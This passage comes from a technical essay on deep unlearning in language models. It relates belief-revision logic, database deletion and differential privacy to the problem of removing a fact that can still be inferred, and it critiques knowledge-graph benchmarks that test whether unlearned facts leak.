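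Someone with access to the model's parameters may not need the supporting facts at all. If further training can bring a deleted fact back, as the MATS summary suggests, then removing Xavier's marriage blocks one way of deducing the target, but training could still restore the target directly. There is some doubt about how common this is, because Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. A fact that seems to have come back may therefore have come partly from the test. The same caution applies to testing deep unlearning. A tester who puts Camila's marriage in the prompt and gets Wyatt's name back has shown that the model still knows who Xavier's father is, but has supplied the other fact needed for the deduction.

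Accepting all four premises still doesn't settle whether the supporting facts should go, because removing them has drawbacks for other people. Neither Xavier nor Wyatt asked the model to forget Xavier's marriage or that he is Wyatt's father. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) frame unlearning as a problem of asymmetric generalization, in which forgetting should stay narrow while retention reaches widely. By that standard, removing a true and unobjectionable fact about Xavier would be a mistake. A developer who sides with Wu and colleagues still has to choose among the minimal sets, perhaps by looking for a minimum cut, the least damaging set of removals that separates the target from its support. A developer who sides with Peleg and colleagues could keep both facts about Xavier and tell Camila plainly that her request covers only what the model says about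 her child, and that others may still be able to work out the rest.

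## Why the full set of facts to remove cannot be specified

A developer who decides to remove supporting facts must choose which ones. Logicians have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s, because a person who gives up one belief must also give up enough other beliefs that the remaining ones no longer imply it. Their theory describes the possible choices exactly, but whoever applies it must still choose among them.

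### Giving up a belief

The standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains all its own logical consequences. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so Isaac Levi interprets K as what the person is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. The same interpretation suits the deductive closure of a model's facts, which often includes conclusions the model would never produce.

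Contracting K by a sentence p means replacing K with a smaller set, written K ÷ p, that doesn't imply p. One could keep as much as possible by choosing a remainder, a subset of K that doesn't imply p but would if it were any larger. There are usually several remainders. AGM's method, partial meet contraction, selects the best of them and keeps only the sentences that they all share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, proved that these contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six conditions:

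- Closure: the result contains all its own consequences.
- Success: the result doesn't imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: contraction adds nothing.
- Vacuity: if K didn't contain p, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment.
- Recovery: adding p back restores everything that contraction removed.

Deep unlearning requires a model to meet the success condition. Recovery, written K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, is meant to prevent unnecessary losses, and it is the most disputed of the six conditions. In one counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. They later learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would make them believe in the son and the daughter again, although the new source mentioned neither.

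Recovery holds in AGM because K is so large that whenever it contains q, it also contains "if p, then q". Contracting by p never removes that conditional, so adding p back also restores q. People rarely hold such conditionals as beliefs in their own right, so other theorists start from a belief base, a set of sentences that people hold independently of one another. When a base loses a belief, it also loses whatever depended on that belief, and recovery fails. A model's stored facts are more like a base. If a developer removes the target fact and the records of Wyatt's father, and Camila later withdraws her request, restoring the target doesn't restore those records.

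### The same operation in the Flores family

*Kernel contraction* (Hansson, 1994) proposed a more general method that also works for belief bases. A p-kernel is a set of beliefs that implies p and has no smaller subset that does. An incision function selects at least one belief from each kernel, and kernel contraction removes exactly the selected beliefs.

Given the ten facts used earlier to calculate recall, the husband-and-father rule and the inverse rules, the target, that Camila's child is Wyatt, has six kernels. The last two columns show two possible incisions.

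| Kernel | Cut Wyatt's link to Xavier | Cut the marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's child is Wyatt | Camila's child is Wyatt | Camila's child is Wyatt |
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | Wyatt's mother is Camila | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier | Wyatt's father | Camila's husband |
| Camila's husband is Xavier; Xavier's child is Wyatt | Xavier's child | Camila's husband |
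| Xavier's wife is Camila; Wyatt's father is Xavier | Wyatt's father | Xavier's wife |
| Xavier's wife is Camila; Xavier's child is Wyatt | Xavier's child | Xavier's wife |

The incisions are the father set and the husband set from the earlier example, and each removes four different facts. The remaining facts can imply the target only if they contain a kernel. So removing a set of facts achieves deep unlearning exactly when the set includes at least one fact from every kernel, and the set is minimal when no smaller part of it would do the same.

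Kernel contraction can also remove more facts than necessary. An incision function could remove both records of Wyatt's link to Xavier and also "Camila's husband is Xavier", though removing that third fact adds no protection. Partial meet contraction rules this out, but it still allows three results here: removing the father set, the husband set, or all six family facts.

Nothing in the logic favours the marriage over Wyatt's link to his father. AGM's main tool for such choices is entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation, with the least useful given up first. Gärdenfors's conditions for a ranking include dominance, by which a belief can't rank above anything it implies. Under the inverse rules, "Camila's husband is Xavier" and "Xavier's wife is Camila" imply each other, so they must rank equally. Dominance doesn't rank either of them against "Wyatt's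 father is Xavier", because neither implies that statement or is implied by it.

Entrenchment is also the wrong measure for choosing which facts to remove. It ranks beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry and favours keeping general laws over single facts, so it would protect the kinship rule if that rule were itself a belief. Wu and colleagues also protect it by treating the rules as fixed, which is sensible because a model that had lost the rule would still give out both facts about Xavier, and anyone who knows how families work could combine them. But a developer choosing between those two facts needs to know who relies on each one and how much it exposes Camila, which can't be judged from its usefulness in inquiry.

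### Deleting a derived fact from a database

Database researchers face the same choice. A deductive database stores some facts and derives others from them by rules. If a user asks to delete a derived fact, there is no single record to erase. A collection of derived facts is called a view, and *Dynamic Aspects*, a textbook chapter on how databases change, describes translating a change in a view into changes to the stored data as "much more challenging" than keeping a view up to date.

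Delhibabu (2015), in *Dynamics of Belief*, connects this problem to kernel contraction. His knowledge bases have fixed rules and changeable facts, and deleting a derived fact means removing something from each of its explanations. In one of his examples, a staff member's chair is the head of their research group, and a user wants the database to show that Gerhard is Aravindan's chair. Adding Aravindan to Gerhard's group is enough, and he can stay in his present group too. An algorithm that also deleted his present membership would produce the right answer, but Delhibabu argues that it couldn't be rational, because that membership isn't relevant to the request. He concludes that updates need a "relevance policy". Such a policy rules out needless deletions, but it doesn't settle whether to delete the fact about Xavier's marriage or the one about Wyatt's father, since both are relevant.

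Choosing the deletion that loses the fewest facts doesn't always settle which ones to remove either, because several deletions can tie. In an example from *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016), an author named John has published in two journals that both cover XML, a data format. The database can derive that he has published on XML through either journal, using the record of his authorship and the record of the journal's topic. Removing one of these two records for each journal deletes the answer, and there are four ways to do that. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) also gives four deletions that tie for the fewest records removed.

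A developer could instead minimize the number of other conclusions that a deletion destroys. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) treats this as a separate problem from minimizing the stored facts removed, and the two problems can have different answers. The father set and the husband set each contain four facts. But suppose the model also stores the fact that Xavier has a brother, Tomas. The rules then imply that Wyatt is Tomas's nephew, and of the two deletions, only removing the father set destroys that conclusion.

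The closest match to unlearning is the generalized deletion propagation problem in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (2024). The user lists queries that must lose at least a given number of answers and queries that must keep at least a given number, and can add queries whose losses should be as small or as large as possible. These lists correspond to a forget set and a retain set, and the method can search for a deletion that satisfies them. The method depends on the user writing the lists and on the database containing every relevant fact.

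### Why a forget request doesn't determine the set

Camila asks for one fact to be removed, and the rules give at least two minimal sets of facts whose removal would protect it. In the dataset of Wu and colleagues, most facts have at least six such sets. A developer could avoid choosing between the sets by removing every fact that appears in any of them, as the strictest form of partial meet contraction does. In the Flores family this would remove two extra facts, but for a person with many relatives it would remove far more.

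Choosing a set separately for each request can also remove more facts than necessary. Suppose the developer removes the father set for Camila, and Xavier then asks the model to forget his marriage. The model loses the marriage as well, although removing only the marriage would have satisfied both requests. The right set for Camila therefore depends on future requests. It also depends on later training, because a new fact, such as the name of Wyatt's sister, can create a new kernel.

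The rules are harder to list than the facts. A database designer writes the rules down, but people draw conclusions from any regularity they notice, and most regularities are only probable. Deciding which sets of facts are kernels therefore requires a probability threshold. Suppose 400 men in the county are the right age to be Camila's son. One in 50 has the surname Ross, one in four was born in the right town, and the two clues are independent. Knowing that Camila's husband is a Ross leaves 8 candidates, knowing the son's birthplace leaves 100, and knowing both leaves 2. If the developer counts a fact as inferable when a guess has at least a one in ten chance of being right, the surname must be removed. If the threshold is one in three, removing either clue is enough.

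The construction also assumes that removing a fact never makes a new conclusion follow. This is true under strict rules but not under probable inference. Suppose the model knows that Xavier was married before he met Camila. The earlier marriage makes the target fact, that Wyatt is Camila's son, less certain, so deleting the marriage would make the target easier to infer. A developer therefore can't protect the target simply by removing more facts.

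Even with perfect rules, the developer would need a list of what the model knows. Wu and colleagues could compute minimal sets because they had invented the facts. For a deployed model, they distinguish a white-box case, in which the developer knows all the rules and facts, from a black-box case, in which the developer doesn't. Real models fall in the second case, because a model's failure to answer a question doesn't prove that it lacks the fact. If a minimal set contains ten facts, the developer has to find all ten, since missing even one leaves the target deducible. With a 95% chance of finding each fact, the chance of finding all ten is about 60%, assuming the searches are independent.

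Two models that give identical answers may also need different deletions. Work on belief bases gives the example of two people who hold all the same beliefs for different reasons, so the same news leads them to opposite conclusions. Similarly, one model might infer that Wyatt's mother is Camila only from the target fact, while another learned it separately. Removing the target fact would also remove the mother fact from the first model but not from the second.

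Making a fuller list creates its own privacy problem. To find every fact that supports the target, the developer would have to question the model about Camila's husband, home, relatives and work, and record the answers. The resulting file would reveal much more about her than the fact she wanted removed.

### What the person asking already knows

The discussion so far assumes that the derivation uses only facts in the model. But a user may supply some of the facts, and *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) gives a general argument that no useful release of data can guard against this completely.

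In 1977, Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork argues that this goal can't be met. Suppose that someone's exact height is private and that a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but combined with the database it gives her height. The attacker can learn it even if Gross isn't in the database, so deleting her record wouldn't protect her.

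The theorem shows that such an outside fact exists for any release that meets a few technical conditions. In the simplest version, the proof runs as follows:

1. The release teaches its users the answers to some questions, which they couldn't have predicted. Call the list of answers w.
2. Someone who can see the whole database picks a private fact y about it, and uses w and a random seed s to generate a string r that looks random and is as long as y.
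3. They combine y with r to get y ⊕ r, which scrambles y as a secret key would, and give the attacker s and y ⊕ r.
4. An attacker with access to the release learns w, recomputes r and unscrambles y. Without the release, the message is close to random noise.

The two attackers' chances of success differ by at least 1 − (γ + μ + ε), where γ is the small chance that the method finds no suitable private fact, μ bounds the chance of learning a private fact from the release alone, and ε measures how far r is from truly random. A more elaborate version works when the release gives only approximately correct answers. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas any database user may be the attacker, and attackers see the same answers as legitimate users.

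The main point of the argument carries over to language models. A model is useful because it tells people things they didn't know, as the proof requires. The private fact can also be short. Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, and a model that can answer a few dozen hard yes-or-no questions supplies roughly that much information. So unlearning can't ensure that Wyatt's name stays hidden from every possible user unless the model also stops being informative.

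The theorem establishes only that a damaging outside fact exists. In the proof, the person who prepares that fact has seen the database and knows the secret, for example that Wyatt was Camila's son, and so could simply tell the attacker. The proof therefore does not show how often real users hold a damaging fact by accident.

The height example is closer to what could happen to Camila. Suppose a neighbour remembers her saying that her son won the county baking prize in 2019, and the model can name Wyatt as the winner. The kinship rules don't cover prizes, and the developer had no reason to think that a list of winners concerned Camila. Removing the fact about the prize would stop this neighbour from identifying her son, but another might remember which school play he was in. Protecting Camila from every such neighbour would mean removing almost everything that distinguishes Wyatt from other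 people.

A developer can still guard against outside facts that many people are likely to have, such as those on public registers, but has to decide which ones to assume. Dwork gave up the absolute goal and instead limited only the extra risk that comes from including a person's data.

### Narrower promises

Since the full set can't be listed, a developer can make a narrower promise. For example, they can name a set of rules, as Wu and colleagues do, and promise that the target won't follow from the remaining facts by those rules. This promise is precise, and it can be checked where the facts are known. But it doesn't cover inferences outside the rules, and any errors in the rules also affect the promise, so Camila would need to see the rules to know what she had been promised.

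Another option is to limit the number of hops or rule applications. This makes the search manageable, but a one-step limit fails even in the Flores family. Only three kernels give the target in one step: the target itself, the mother fact, and the pair of facts naming Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Removing the target, the mother fact and "Wyatt's father is Xavier" therefore meets the one-step standard. But "Xavier's child is Wyatt" remains in the model, so the target can still be derived in two steps.

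A higher limit would catch this case, but the number of facts within the limit grows fast. If every person or thing in the model's knowledge is linked to 20 others, there are up to 400 facts at two hops and 8,000 at three. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how easily someone could make the inference. A program can easily follow a long chain of family records, while a shared surname suggests the answer in a single step, even though no rule includes that step.

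A developer can name a subject and have a model write about it instead of listing facts. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o-mini only the name of a domain, such as biosecurity. The model divides the domain into 10 subdomains and writes 20 bullet points on each subdomain for each of four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD. It then turns each of the 800 points into five textbook-style chapters. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and use the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

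They compared this set with Li and colleagues' expert-made set and with two simpler substitutes. One contains key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given a keyword, and the other contains passages it picked out of large text collections. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions after unlearning with RMU, where guessing gives 25%.

| Forget set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
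| None (before unlearning) | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Made by experts | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Generated textbook | 30.9% | 49.2% |
| Filtered from existing text | 31.7% | 56.7% |
| Generated from a keyword | 45.7% | 71.2% |

On Mistral, the generated textbook did as well as the experts' set. On Llama 3, it removed about half as much, and the keyword set removed nothing. All four sets were meant to represent the same domain, so naming a domain doesn't determine what a model will lose.

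Zhu and colleagues describe their generated sets as comparable overall to the experts' sets. They tested two models with three unlearning methods and scored each result by averaging the percentage fall in accuracy on the target questions with the percentage change in general ability. For biosecurity, the experts' set scored higher in five of the six comparisons. For cybersecurity, the two sets scored within a point of each other in four of the six, and the generated set scored far higher in another. The generated textbook worked better than excerpts from the novels at removing knowledge of Harry Potter, consistent with the earlier finding that new wordings often work better than the original text. The researchers credit the variety of the generated text for its performance, and found that this variety fell when they removed steps from the generation process.

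A generated set covers what GPT-4o-mini writes when asked about a subject, so it may miss some of what the target model knows or some of the facts that support the dangerous parts. It can also include too much. When the researchers used the generated biosecurity set with another method, representation rerouting, Mistral's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 59.6% to 47.7%. With the experts' set, the score was 59.4%.

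The approach suits subjects that many people have written about, but not Camila's family. If the developer asked another model to write a textbook about the Flores family, it would probably invent most of the contents. If it got them right, that model would also need to unlearn them.

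## Knowledge graphs as tests of incomplete forgetting

Researchers use knowledge graphs to check how strongly a target fact still follows from what a model retains after unlearning, even if nobody can list in advance every fact that supports the target. A knowledge graph is a network of triples, in which people, places and things are points and each triple is a labelled link between two of them. Public graphs such as Wikidata and YAGO cover enough of the world for testers to use them to write questions about real people and places, for whom nobody has written out the facts and rules as Wu and colleagues did for their invented families.

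### From a graph to a test

Suppose a public graph covered the Flores family, and a developer had tried to remove the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. A tester would then take these steps:

1. Ask the original model about the target, and continue only if it clearly knows the fact.
2. Look up the people, places and things near Camila in the graph, and ask the unlearned model which relations connect them to her.
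3. Do the same for everything the model connects to Camila, until the chains reach Wyatt or a length limit.
4. Keep the links that lie on a chain from Camila to Wyatt, and record how confident the model was about each.
5. Have a person or a second model judge whether these links imply the target.

If the unlearned model still affirms that Xavier is Camila's husband and that Wyatt is Xavier's child, the judge should conclude that Wyatt is probably Camila's child.

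Wei and colleagues turn this procedure into a definition. They add a confidence u to each triple, which makes it (s, r, o, u), and call the resulting network a confidence-aware knowledge graph. Let G′ be the graph of what the unlearned model retains, e the target, and f a judge that scores how strongly a graph supports a fact. An unlearning method achieves γ-knowledge unlearning if

$$f(G',e)\le\gamma$$

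The score f(G′, e) is the target's residual inferability, and γ is the highest score the developer will tolerate. Deep unlearning is the special case in which f is 1 if the target lies in the deductive closure and 0 otherwise. The general definition also covers evidence that strict rules miss. For example, a model may have lost the fact that someone runs a company but retain the facts that this person signs its executive decisions and attends its board meetings.

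The definition requires a judge who knows how all facts bear on one another and a complete graph of the facts the model retains. Neither exists, so every practical test approximates both.

### Two hundred facts from YAGO

Wei and colleagues used YAGO3-10, which combines material from Wikipedia, Wikidata and the dictionary WordNet. It has 123,182 entities, 37 kinds of relation and more than a million triples, many of which probably appear in language models' training data. They tested two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and picked 200 target facts that each model had learned.

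Their prompt names two entities and a relation and asks whether the relation holds, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. They measure the model's uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$$

The entropy H is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when it is evenly split among the three answers. A triple counts as retained if "Yes" is the most probable answer and H is at most 1. When H is exactly 1, the probability of "Yes" is between 50% and 77%. At each step, the search considers everything within three links of the current entity in YAGO, and follows chains of up to three links.

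OpenAI's o4-mini then judges the surviving links. Its instructions tell it to treat them as true, to use no outside knowledge, and to give a score from 0 (no logical path to the target) to 5 (strong support). A score of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the target. The unlearning effectiveness score, or UES, is the average relative fall in the judge's score over the set D of target facts:

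$$\text{UES}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e\in D}\frac{f(G_e,e)-f(G'_e,e)}{f(G_e,e)}$$

Here G_e and G′_e are the links that the search finds before and after unlearning. If the judge's score for a target falls from 5 to 2, that target contributes 0.6. For comparison, the researchers calculated a direct score, for which the judge sees only the target triple and the model's confidence in it.

The researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO and three other unlearning methods. One trains the model on random words in place of the right answer. Another, NegGrad+, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained facts. The third, SCRUB, trains the model to match the original model's predictions on retained facts and diverge from them on the targets. The researchers ran each method on both models, with the targets written as sentences or as questions, and either adjusted all of the model's parameters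 or trained a small add-on called LoRA. This makes 40 settings, some of which appear below.

| Setting | Direct score | Score with supporting facts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SCRUB, LoRA, sentences | 0.715 | 0.516 | 28% |
| Qwen, SCRUB, LoRA, questions | 0.914 | 0.777 | 15% |
| Llama, SCRUB, all parameters, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 31% |
| Llama, NPO, LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 15% |
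| Llama, NPO, LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 94% |
| Qwen, random words, LoRA, sentences | 0.026 | −0.052 | 300% |

Wei and colleagues report that the score was lower in all 40 settings once the judge saw the supporting facts. It fell by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half. They conclude that current evaluations overestimate unlearning.

The conclusion is probably right, but the percentages exaggerate the size of the effect. In 23 of the 40 settings the direct score was below 0.2, which means the method had barely removed the target, and even a small further fall is a large percentage. The 300% drop in the table is a change of 0.078. These settings also provide little evidence about whether a removed target can still be inferred. In the twelve settings with a direct score of at least 0.5, the relative drop ranged from 2% to 31%, with a median of about 15%. The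 direction of the effect also mostly follows from the design, since showing the judge more facts can hardly make the target look less inferable.

The average fall in score also does not show how many targets can no longer be inferred. A target that goes from 5 to 3 contributes 0.4 to the UES, even though it is still inferable on the judge's scale. SCRUB's 0.516 on Qwen could mean that every target's score fell by about half, or that about half of the scores fell to zero and the rest did not change. The share of targets scoring below 3 would measure forgetting as the definition states it, with γ set at 2.

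In one of the researchers' examples, the target fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the entropy of the model's answer rose from 0.252 to 1.127, which is over the threshold. But the model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.512) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.441), and the judge inferred the target from these two facts. The inference is only a reasonable guess, because a property company can own many buildings and hire many architects. Unlearning may also have only partly removed the target, since an entropy of 1.127 is compatible with the model still giving "Yes" a probability of 72%.

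Some of the leaks in the examples are closer to restatements of the forgotten fact than to supporting facts. For example, the model lost the fact that the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. but still affirmed that he worked at Wanderers F.C. The gap between the two scores therefore includes both leaks like this one, which nearly everyone would consider failures, and leaks like the one about Brookfield Place, which only people who require deep unlearning would count.

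### Questions generated from a graph

*GONE* takes its facts from two graphs. Wikidata supplies encyclopedic triples, such as a film's director, an organization's headquarters or a person's citizenship. ConceptNet supplies everyday associations, such as what a tool is used for. For each target fact, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes one direct question, two paraphrases, one inverse question, two two-hop questions, one three-hop question, and one question about an unrelated fact that unlearning should leave intact. Each question also appears as a fill-in-the-blank sentence. After the researchers dropped questions that the original models couldn't answer, 1,866 remained, of which 252 test retained facts.

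*GONE* measures forgetting as 1 minus ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in order in the model's answer. It presents this as an advantage over the method of Wei and colleagues because it doesn't need a model as judge.

The paper also proposes an unlearning method, Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS), which adds a second term to the NPO loss. For each target, NEDS finds up to ten facts that are near it in the graph and similar in meaning, and continues ordinary training on them so that the model doesn't lose them along with the target. The table gives results for ordinary questions on Wikidata facts. The rows marked "refusal prompt" come from a model with unchanged parameters that is instructed to refuse questions about the target.

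| Model | Method | Forgetting, direct | Forgetting, inverse | Forgetting, multi-hop | Recall of retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal prompt | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 8B | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
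| Mistral 7B | NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal prompt | 0.981 | 0.532 | 0.967 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Llama, NEDS looks far better than NPO at forgetting. On Mistral the two perform equally well, except that NPO forgets more inverses and NEDS keeps more of the retained facts. No method does well on ConceptNet's everyday associations, which are harder to remove without damaging the model.

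The perfect scores for NEDS conflict with other results in the same paper. One experiment replaced some of the neighbouring facts with random ones to test how much NEDS depends on them. With no replacements, NEDS scored only 0.062 on direct questions and 0.223 on multi-hop questions for Llama 3, against 1.000 for both in the main results. The untouched model scored 0.074 on direct questions, so NEDS seems to have removed nothing in this experiment. The paper presents the experiment as evidence that the method is robust and doesn't explain the difference. In another test, the average probability of the correct answer to direct questions on the target facts fell only from 0.943 to 0.786 after NEDS. The average could stay that high if the first word of the answer became very improbable and the later words remained easy to predict, but it fits poorly with a model that never gives the answer.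 Until someone else reproduces the main results, they deserve less weight than perfect scores normally would.

NEDS also did worse at sparing related facts on RWKU, an older benchmark that tests how well models forget famous people. It lowered the score on questions about the targets from 79.6 to 50.9, the largest drop among the five methods tested, but it also lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 57.7. The other four methods kept that score above 80. *GONE* is unlikely to reveal this kind of damage because its retained facts must lie more than three links from the target in the graph, where unlearning is least likely to disturb them.

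The paper's multi-hop questions test whether a model has forgotten the consequences of a target fact, not the facts that support it, so they are not the test of deep unlearning that the paper describes. One chain runs from a film to its director to the director's citizenship. If the target is who directed the film, a question about the director's country tests a consequence of the target. NEDS could even make the supporting facts harder to remove. Applied to the Flores family, it might pick Camila's marriage and Xavier's link to Wyatt as neighbouring facts and train the model to retain both. The benchmark would then report complete forgetting, even though anyone could still work out who Camila's child is from those two facts.

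More graph-based tests have since appeared. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* pairs MQuAKE facts that share an entity and has GPT-4o write a question from each pair without naming that entity. A second language model splits each question into single steps, and the researchers discard questions whose steps don't match the original facts or that have more than one valid answer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* measures how much unlearning reduces a model's confidence in each path of facts that implies the target.

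ROUGE-L and language model judges both make errors when marking answers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* gives the example of a model that answers "soccer" when the reference answer is "association football". ROUGE-L scores this answer as completely wrong, which a test of unlearning counts as perfect forgetting. Training that only changes how a model phrases its answers will therefore seem more effective at forgetting than it is. A language model judge would accept "soccer", but it makes other errors.

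### Clues that the graph doesn't contain

A search that starts from a reference graph can't find facts the graph leaves out. If YAGO has no entry for a person, the tester never asks about them and misses any chain that runs through them. Such gaps make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and add that developers often don't disclose their training data, so a model may hold facts that no public graph covers.

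The problem is most serious for the people with the strongest reasons to ask for removal. *GONE* includes only entities with at least 12 linked pages on Wikipedia and related sites. It argues that the approach would also work for private individuals because they have enough connections, such as an employer and a home town. A model may have learned these connections, but a tester still needs a graph that records them. To test whether information about Camila's child is protected, someone would first have to build a graph of her family, which raises the privacy problem described earlier.

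The search also misses some connections because it follows links only from subject to object. Suppose a model retains that Camila's husband is Xavier, that Xavier's surname is Ross, and that Wyatt's surname is Ross. A search from Camila to Wyatt reaches the surname and stops, because the link between Wyatt and his surname runs from the person to the name. The same happens if Camila and Wyatt were born in the same town. Ignoring the direction of links would catch these cases, but it would also connect Camila to every other Ross and everyone else born in the town.

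A graph doesn't need labelled relations. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) connect two entities whenever the source text mentions them together, and weight each link by how often this happens. They built one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about United States senators, then scored each question by how many well-connected entities it names. Before unlearning, models were more likely to answer higher-scoring questions correctly (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After unlearning with the Who's Harry Potter method, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a term that preserves other outputs, it turned negative, between −0.14 and −0.25.

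This kind of graph could pick up a clue such as the list of baking prizewinners that names Wyatt, which no kinship relation covers. But it doesn't record what connects the two names, so a judge can't infer anything specific from it. Shah and colleagues use theirs to predict which questions will leak before running the unlearning. They also rewrote questions to name more of the connected entities, and recall after unlearning with Who's Harry Potter rose from 0.11 to 0.69. That is a very large effect for such a weak correlation, and part of it may come from the rewriting itself, because replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill gives the model a hint.

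### What a "Yes" is worth

A language model's confidence is only useful if it matches how often the model is right. Wei and colleagues checked this on 370 true and 370 false triples, all verified by hand. Llama 3's raw confidence was far too low, with an average gap of 0.475 between confidence and accuracy. A standard correction that rescales the probabilities reduced this gap to 0.031. For Qwen, the gap fell from 0.083 to 0.067.

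These figures apply to a set in which half of the triples are true. In the search, nearly all candidates are false, because the tester tries many relations between many pairs of entities. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are true, and a model answers "Yes" to 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On the balanced set, 95% of its "Yes" answers would be right. In the search, it would affirm 18 true links and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its "Yes" answers would be right. The real error rate may be lower, since many candidates are absurd and easy to reject, while the researchers chose false triples that looked plausible. But some false links do get through, as in one of their example supporting chains, which places Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, inside the town of Pineville.

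Another weakness of questions that supply both names is that the model may guess. One of the targets was that San Martín Province is in San Martín, and a model that had never read about Peru might say "Yes" to that. As with the questions in EDU-RELAT, a real attacker may not have both names. But recognition may be the right standard if the attacker has a short list of candidates and only wants to know which is correct.

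Errors in the other direction make unlearning look better than it is. When the researchers trained on targets written as questions, they used the same format as the test, so a model could learn to avoid saying "Yes" in that format without losing any facts. With NPO and LoRA on Llama, only 6.3% of the supporting facts survived, although 93.6% of the answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. It is hard to see how a method that received only the targets could single out the supporting facts so precisely. A simpler explanation is that every supporting fact began as a "Yes", while the neighbouring facts also included questions that the model had answered with "No" or "Unknown". A model that had become reluctant to say "Yes" would lose nearly all of the former and keep many of the latter. (The researchers call the surviving share recall, so on their measure lower is better, unlike the recall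 of Wu and colleagues.)

Some models stopped following the format. After full training on questions, between 15% and 26% of Llama's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same under three of the five methods, and many answers fell outside the three options. A model that can no longer answer anything shows no remaining links on this test, so it scores near 1. A tester can guard against this by asking about facts far from the target in the same format and by repeating some of the questions in ordinary prose.

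### Whether a model can judge

Wei and colleagues read their judge's written reasoning on 50 targets and found no case in which it used outside knowledge. But a model's explanation doesn't necessarily show everything that influenced its score, and the judge, o4-mini, has probably learned many of these facts from Wikipedia. If it has learned who designed Brookfield Place, it may accept a weak argument for the right firm but reject an equally weak argument for a wrong one.

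A tester could look for this by replacing every name with an invented one and checking whether the scores change, but that would also hide some legitimate evidence, such as the resemblance between "Sohag Governorate" and "Sohag". A better control would keep the names and test false targets too. If the retained facts support the claim that Mooresville is in Iredell County, the tester should also check how well they support the claim that it is in another county. If the scores are similar, someone relying on the model would learn very little about which county is right. The search only collects chains that end at the right answer, so without this control a tester can't distinguish a leak from a model that links almost everything to almost everything. Wei and colleagues don't report such a test.

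They also compared the judge's scores with those of three PhD students, after hiding some of the links at random to vary the difficulty. The scores correlated strongly, though the paper shows this in a plot and gives no coefficient. The disagreements that it describes show errors on both sides:

- A human rater gave a score of 0 to the claim that the Polish district of Gmina Cybinka is in Słubice County, although the target itself was among the 47 listed triples and the model was almost certain of it. The judge gave 5.
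- For Mooresville, the judge gave 1 and the human rater gave 4. The rater had found a chain that puts Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, that county in Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County.
- In its reasoning about Mooresville, the judge called an entropy of 0.268 "very confident" and one of 0.465 "less confident". Its instructions put both in the band called "confident".

The Mooresville case shows a problem with the test as well as with the judge. The instructions are to treat every link as true, and by that rule the human rater was right. But all three links are false, although the conclusion is true. A person who got these answers from the model would notice that a county can't lie inside a town and would stop trusting the chain. The test needs a rule for whether the judge should reason from the links as given or as a sensible attacker would, and attackers can also check links elsewhere.

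The result also depends on the judge. Wei and colleagues point out that real attackers may reason better than either their model or their students. A more capable judge would find more chains and measure less forgetting in the same unlearned model, so scores from different judges aren't comparable, and a target that passes with one judge may fail with another.

### Adding up weak clues

Suppose a model retains ten clues to the name of Camila's child, each of which would reveal it to an attacker with a probability of 0.2. If the clues work independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

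$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}=1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

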